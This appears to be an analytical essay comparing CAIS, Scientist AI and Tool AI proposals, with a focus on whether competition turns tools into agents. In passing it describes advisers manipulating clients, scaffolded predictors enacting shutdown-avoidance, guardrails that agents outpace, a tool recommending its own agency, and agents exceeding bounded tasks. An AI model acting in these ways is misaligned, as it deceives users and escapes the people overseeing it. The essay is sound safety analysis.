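Suppose plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 8, and a client who hears honest descriptions has a 50 percent chance of accepting A and a 90 percent chance of accepting B. The first adviser scores A at 5 and B at 7.2, so it recommends the worse plan because the client is more likely to accept it. It could also raise its score by describing A misleadingly, if that pushed the chance of acceptance above 72 percent. The second adviser recommends A and cannot improve its score by changing the wording.

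This removes the incentive to manipulate the client but doesn't create one to inform them, so some other rule has to govern the wording. Drexler suggests that the system offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, though he warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages have a perverse appeal.

Bengio's rule on training is stricter, because it forbids scoring the Predictor on real-world results, even when those results assume that the advice is accepted. The scaffold could query the Predictor for the patient's chance of recovery under each treatment, and a doctor could compare the answers. Drexler's second adviser still has a real-world target, and if developers measure that target badly, the adviser might recommend a treatment that improves the patient's test results more than the patient's health.

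The difference shrinks when someone asks the Predictor for a plan. Bengio and colleagues concede that choosing plans that are likely to succeed could resemble maximising a reward. If the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the system may also find a plan that satisfies them only through a loophole. They propose that the guardrail reject requests whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely, which would catch contradictory requests but not every loophole.

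Of these proposals, Tool AI offers the least protection against manipulation. Withholding autonomy stops a system from acting on its own advice, but it does not stop the advice from being manipulative. A tool trained on user approval could learn to flatter its users while remaining passive.

### A Predictor in a loop

Bengio and colleagues list ways a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. In one, the user asks the Predictor what a capable agent would do next to achieve a goal, and a scaffold carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and submits it. The Predictor hasn't changed, and it still keeps no memory between questions. But the question now contains the goal, the growing record of events serves as memory, and the scaffold supplies the affordances, so the complete system has all three pillars.

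In Karnofsky's terms, the user has replaced the instruction to display with an instruction to execute. In Aguirre's terms, the system is no longer a tool, because it was already intelligent and general and the loop has added autonomy. Under Drexler's definition, the classification depends more on the task. A loop that books a trip within a budget and then stops could be an ordinary service. A loop meant to increase a company's profits indefinitely comes close to a unitary agent, even though its parts are separate programs.

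In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build agents in this way. They want any agency the system needs to sit in the scaffold, where people can audit the code and the guardrail can check each action. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in a neural network. However, once a scaffold carries out the predictions, predicting an agent is little safer than being one. If most capable agents in some situation would try to avoid being switched off, an honest Predictor will predict this, and the scaffold will act on that prediction unless the guardrail intervenes.

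Checking one action at a time may also be too weak. If the guardrail allows any action with up to a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, and the system takes 1,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one harmful result is about 63 percent. The guardrail for a loop would therefore need to limit the total risk across the whole run.

### Cancer research under the three designs

Cancer research takes years and requires experiments, so answering a single question well is not enough. Drexler argues that automating biomedical research does not require anyone to define human welfare for a machine. In his model, separate services, rather than one system told to cure cancer, could search the literature, design molecules, plan trials and look for faults in the plans, while people decided which results to pursue. He argues similarly that the high-level task of engineering design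 breaks down into distinct parts that don't resemble the work of an agent, and that human oversight adds value to it.

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. Scientist AI forms several theories that could explain the data and proposes experiments that would help to tell them apart. People perform or simulate the experiments, and the results become new data. The system favours experiments with a high expected information gain. For an experiment e with possible outcomes y, and theories T, this is

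Gain(e) = Σ_T,y P(T, y | e) × log₂ [P(y | T, e) / P(y | e)].

For example, two theories about why a tumour resists a drug may be equally likely. If one predicts with certainty that blocking a particular enzyme will restore the drug's effect, and the other predicts with certainty that it won't, testing this gives one bit of information, which is enough to decide between them. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result gives no information about which is right.

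There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so the plan is to train a network to generate good ones. The system draws a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory, then an outcome that the theory makes likely. The ratio in the formula shows how much that outcome would favour the theory. After many such cases, a second network learns to estimate the gain directly, and its estimates train the generator. This all takes place in simulation, so the generator's reward does not depend on what happens in a real laboratory.

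But information gain is a poor guide to what researchers should do. Leaving treatable patients untreated might be very informative, which is why Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail screen the experiments. The most informative experiment may also not help develop a treatment, so people still have to decide which theories are worth testing. And a system that selects experiments for the knowledge they produce has a mild preference about the future, even if the Predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a system might try to tamper with its sources of information, and propose excluding tampering from the experiments it can consider.

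Aguirre's version would look most like current practice. Narrow systems would predict protein structures, general assistants would help with reading and analysis, and researchers would combine the results. His scheme rules out a highly capable general system that runs the whole programme by itself.

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. This matters less in a research programme than in a single conversation, because a laboratory can make the protein and test it in cells and animals. The tests might not reveal a harm that takes decades to appear.

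In all three designs, having people carry out every experiment by hand would limit the speed of research. Drexler's design allows agents for laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues also consider agents restricted to a specialised domain, such as one that operates robotic equipment for drug discovery, perhaps with Scientist AI as a guardrail. Aguirre's definition allows such an agent too. A fast cancer programme would therefore probably include agents under any of these proposals, which differ mainly in how much of the programme a single agent may direct.

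### A destination or a step toward safe agents

Karnofsky saw tool AI partly as a step toward a safe agent. He thought a sufficiently capable tool could help researchers work out how to build one, and would make most earlier theory on the subject unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues similarly want to use Scientist AI to investigate whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrusted agent given the same job could propose a design with a hidden back door. They want a safe agent because humanity might need one to counter a dangerous system that someone else had built.

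Aguirre treats tool AI as the goal for now. He allows that people may eventually choose to build more independent systems that act as "wise and powerful benefactors", but only if humanity as a whole decides to, and only after it has the science and institutions to do so safely. The website for *Keep the Future Human* sets a similar condition, that nobody should build systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy "until we can guarantee they are secure".

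Drexler's model includes bounded agents from the start, so neither description fits it well. It also has no later stage at which a unitary agent takes over, because Drexler expects self-modifying agents to become less useful even as they become easier to build.

These positions require intelligence and agency to stay separate for different lengths of time. If non-agentic AI is a step towards safe agents, the separation has to last until researchers know how to build one. If non-agentic AI is the final goal, or if the research shows that no superintelligent agent can be made safe, the separation has to last as long as anyone could gain by undoing it.

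## Would competition turn these designs into agents?

A safe design does little good if people choose something else. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen predicts that people will choose agents. He argues that agents are more useful than systems that only provide information, that learning to act makes a system more intelligent, and that people in competition adopt what works best.

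### Usefulness, intelligence and rivalry

Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, and would often be glad to skip the driving. Branwen argues that advice is usually a substitute of this kind for the result people want. Asking a person to approve each action also limits speed. He applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people's work takes up a share h of the original time, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

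1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. Suppose a ten-hour job includes one hour of human review, and AI does the other nine hours' work 100 times faster. The job now takes about 65 minutes, of which the person accounts for 60. Dropping the review would cut it to just over five minutes, so the incentive to remove the person grows as the AI improves.

People can also end up making the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people chose among moves that several programs suggested. According to Branwen, from around 2007 players increasingly won because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess is an easy case for automation, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

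The premise about intelligence rests on the value of choosing what to learn from. Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 1 is red up to an unknown boundary and blue beyond it. A system that receives random points needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the boundary to within 0.001. A system that picks its own points needs only about ten, because it can test the middle, discard half the line and repeat. Branwen cites theoretical results with gains of this size. He also uses AlphaGo as an example, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

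These examples show that choosing helps, but Branwen uses "agency" very broadly. He includes a network's choice of which part of an image to examine, which is very different from preferring one state of the world to another. Scientist AI could get some of the same benefit, since Bengio and his co-authors plan to train its experiment generator in simulation, much as AlphaGo learned in a simulated game. But nobody has an exact simulation of a company or a war, so a system that learns by acting in the real world may keep an advantage in those areas.

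Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, and an operator who can't verify an agent's goals may still prefer the tool. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

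That pressure could lead a rival to build an agent instead of the safer design, or lead someone to convert the safer design into an agent, for example by running a predictor in a loop. Conversion requires access to the system, so its makers can do something to prevent it, but they have no such control over what a rival builds. *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's own advice could lead to conversion. A tool that looks for the best plan within its controller's resources may find that it is the most useful of those resources, and so recommend a plan in which it acts as an agent.

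### The demand for unitary agents

Branwen's objection, as stated, barely applies to Drexler's proposal, because his services already include agents for bounded tasks. The relevant question for CAIS is whether competition favours a unitary agent. In section 12 of the 2019 report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler says that people value AI for particular results, such as a spacecraft design or a proof. Since development services can supply any missing skill, he argues, companies and armies would gain little from putting every skill into one agent with its own goals. He also expects services to come first, because they grow out of ordinary research while a unitary agent would require conceptual breakthroughs.

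In Section 27, Drexler accepts that competition will push people to give AI direct control of tactical actions where a slow response loses, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He argues that people can still make the strategic decisions. Strategy unfolds more slowly, so the quality of a choice matters more than its speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Human choice also need not slow the response. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct.

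The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubts that services could compete with a unified agent. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that matches such an agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how one service for understanding and another for writing would share that work. A service that coordinated the others would need to know about many subjects and plan far ahead, which could make it dangerous. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this coordinator into bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

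Ngo also imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and its AI systems may merge into one with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models. In Section 27, Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone removes them, perhaps because more powerful people have lost trust in them. Shareholders can remove an executive, so Ngo's scenario is compatible with that section. Drexler's argument is stronger for choosing goals than for choosing methods, because shareholders may disagree about how much risk to accept, and an AI that is better at reaching goals doesn't settle which goals they should have.

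The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that services will probably arrive first, but in his LessWrong summary of Drexler's report, he expects a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build one. His evidence is end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task from input to output. In vision and language, this method overtook systems that engineers had structured by hand. Drexler argues in section 17 of the report that such training is powerful but limited in scope, and that developers build broad abilities best by combining focused ones. The success of large language models has since supported Shah's view on this point, although it doesn't show that such a network needs lasting goals of its own.

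The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), is more sympathetic to Drexler but has some doubts. He suggests that planning a defence against nuclear attack, with few past cases to learn from, may take common sense that comes from knowing many domains. Drexler accepts this but would still call the planner a service. Alexander also wonders whether agents might be easier to train than services, for instance by practising in simulated worlds, and whether good thinking requires agent-like choices about what to read and whom to ask. He expects pressure to build agents because a system that only proposes plans will be less effective, and he admits that he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Part of the reason is that Drexler's services can also carry out plans, by using bounded agents.

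Drexler conceded in 2019 that somebody would probably build a unitary agent unless others prevented it. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he writes that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He hopes that people will have superintelligent services for security and strategic advice before such agents emerge.

The order of events therefore matters. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asks why someone wouldn't assemble an agent from services as soon as it became possible, leaving no time to prepare. Shah suspects Drexler would answer that such an agent would be little more capable than the services around it. Dai replies that Drexler would then not need to discuss special defences against such an agent, which he does at length. Shah also argues that the training methods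 of the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, so long-range planners might be harder to build. That would give defenders some time, but neither he nor Drexler shows how much.

### A guardrail for other people's agents

Scientist AI is more exposed to competition than CAIS, because its Predictor takes no actions. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours agents and look to global coordination to restrain that competition. If society builds powerful agents anyway, they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail on them.

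In that role, Scientist AI would become more useful as agents spread. It could also check actions without the delay of a human reviewer. But its mistakes would still slow agents down. Suppose it blocks one in every 200 harmless actions. If these errors are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions has a 99 percent chance of at least one needless stop. If a person has to resolve each stop, the delay returns, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to loosen the guardrail or remove it.

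Branwen's premise about intelligence is a more serious problem here. If learning to act makes agents more capable than the Predictor, the Predictor may not foresee where an agent's action will lead. An agent that understood a computer network much better than its guardrail could take a harmful step that looked routine, even though checking a plan is often easier than finding one. The guardrail's developers therefore have to keep its understanding close to that of the best agents.

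Using Scientist AI as a guardrail gives people who want agents a reason to want Scientist AI as well, but it doesn't stop anyone from building an agent without that guardrail. Bengio and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could make developers less cautious, and that some operators might knowingly release self-preserving agents for profit or to cause harm. The proposal therefore still depends on coordination.

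Competition could also affect the Predictor itself. If several companies sold Predictors, buyers would keep the ones whose answers pleased them. Predictors would then be selected for the effects of their answers, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent. Choosing among a handful of products would shape Predictors much less than training does, so this is probably a smaller danger than a customer putting the Predictor in a loop.

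### Changing the incentives

Of the three designs, Tool AI is the most exposed to competition when it withholds autonomy, because people who buy agents are paying for autonomy. A customer can also restore it with a short program. Tegmark therefore wants to change the market. In The Hopium Wars, he calls for binding national safety standards, like those for other powerful technologies, that would require companies to show they could keep a system under control.

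An invented example shows what such a standard has to achieve. Two companies each choose between selling a tool and selling an agent they can't reliably control. The table gives one company's profit.

| | Its rival sells a tool | Its rival sells an agent |
|---|---|---|
| It sells a tool | 100 | 60 |
| It sells an agent | 130 | 80 |

Each company earns more by selling the agent, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both sold tools. If breaking the standard costs a company more than 30 on average, selling the tool becomes the better choice, whatever its rival does. If regulators catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 120 to have this effect.

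A rival in a country without the standard could still earn 130. Tegmark answers that each government has its own reason to restrain its companies, because an AI that nobody can control also threatens the country that builds it. On this view, the United States and China could each adopt standards without first trusting the other. The argument fails if either government believes that it can get ahead and still keep control. Ngo advises against relying on global coordination to stop people building dangerous agents, because such coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it.

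In October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. Such a ban would not affect today's commercial agents. It would also be easier to enforce against companies that train new systems than against people who turn existing ones into agents, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, while running a tool in a loop takes a few lines of code.

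### What teams of agents have done

Companies already sell agents, which *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes to user demand. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article, describes Cognition's software engineering agent, Devin, which can monitor running software and investigate a fault before anyone asks it to. Silas Alberti of Cognition expects 90 percent of agent sessions to start this way within a year or two. He has a product to sell, but Devin does show that customers want systems that act on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will consist only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper.

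There is less evidence that freedom to choose makes agents more capable. In one experiment, Anthropic let 45 agents decide together where to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with independent agents that each had an assigned place to search. The team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, though the team processed about four times as much text. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found flaws with similar efficiency.

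Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is relevant to all three premises. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of AI agents had taken 11 days to write a version in the programming language Lean, which lets a computer check each step. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded using Prove2Me, a platform that maps how each statement depends on others, with a researcher occasionally telling them what to prioritise.

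*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the platform or steering from a researcher. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

The second run took about a ninth of the time, but the absence of a researcher probably explains little of the difference, because he had intervened only occasionally in the first run. The second team had a newer model and many more agents, and it started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. Neither run compared agents with a system that couldn't act. Both teams depended on trying a step, checking it in Lean and correcting mistakes, which supports the claim that acting helps to solve problems. In the second run, the agents did all of this in sandboxes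 (isolated computing environments) with no internet access, so they didn't need goals in the wider world. One company's experiment with its own model also can't show what its rivals will adopt.

The second run is encouraging for Bengio's guardrail. According to Martin, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and the team still finished in little more than a day. But this classifier was not a Scientist AI, and proving a theorem in a sandbox raises fewer hard cases for a monitor than managing a business would.

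The case partly supports Drexler. People chose a goal with a clear end and Lean checked the result, so the team as a whole provided a service in his sense, even though it consisted of agents. But copies of one general model filled every role, whereas he expected specialised systems. The switch from Prove2Me to general-purpose tools also supports Ngo and Shah, who doubted that structure designed by people would stay competitive, although people still supplied the 60 statements. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had bounded tasks too, so giving agents a bounded task does not guarantee that they will stay within it.

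Mathematics suits agents unusually well because Lean can check their proofs. When Anthropic asked teams of agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, every team's game was bad, with baffling controls and a speed that didn't suit human players. The researchers concluded that the models have poor taste in this area and need significant human direction. This fits Drexler's view that people will keep making decisions where the criteria are ambiguous. But if the agents only lack skill, better models will remove the need for direction, and Ngo's chief executive will become unnecessary, like the grandmaster in advanced chess.
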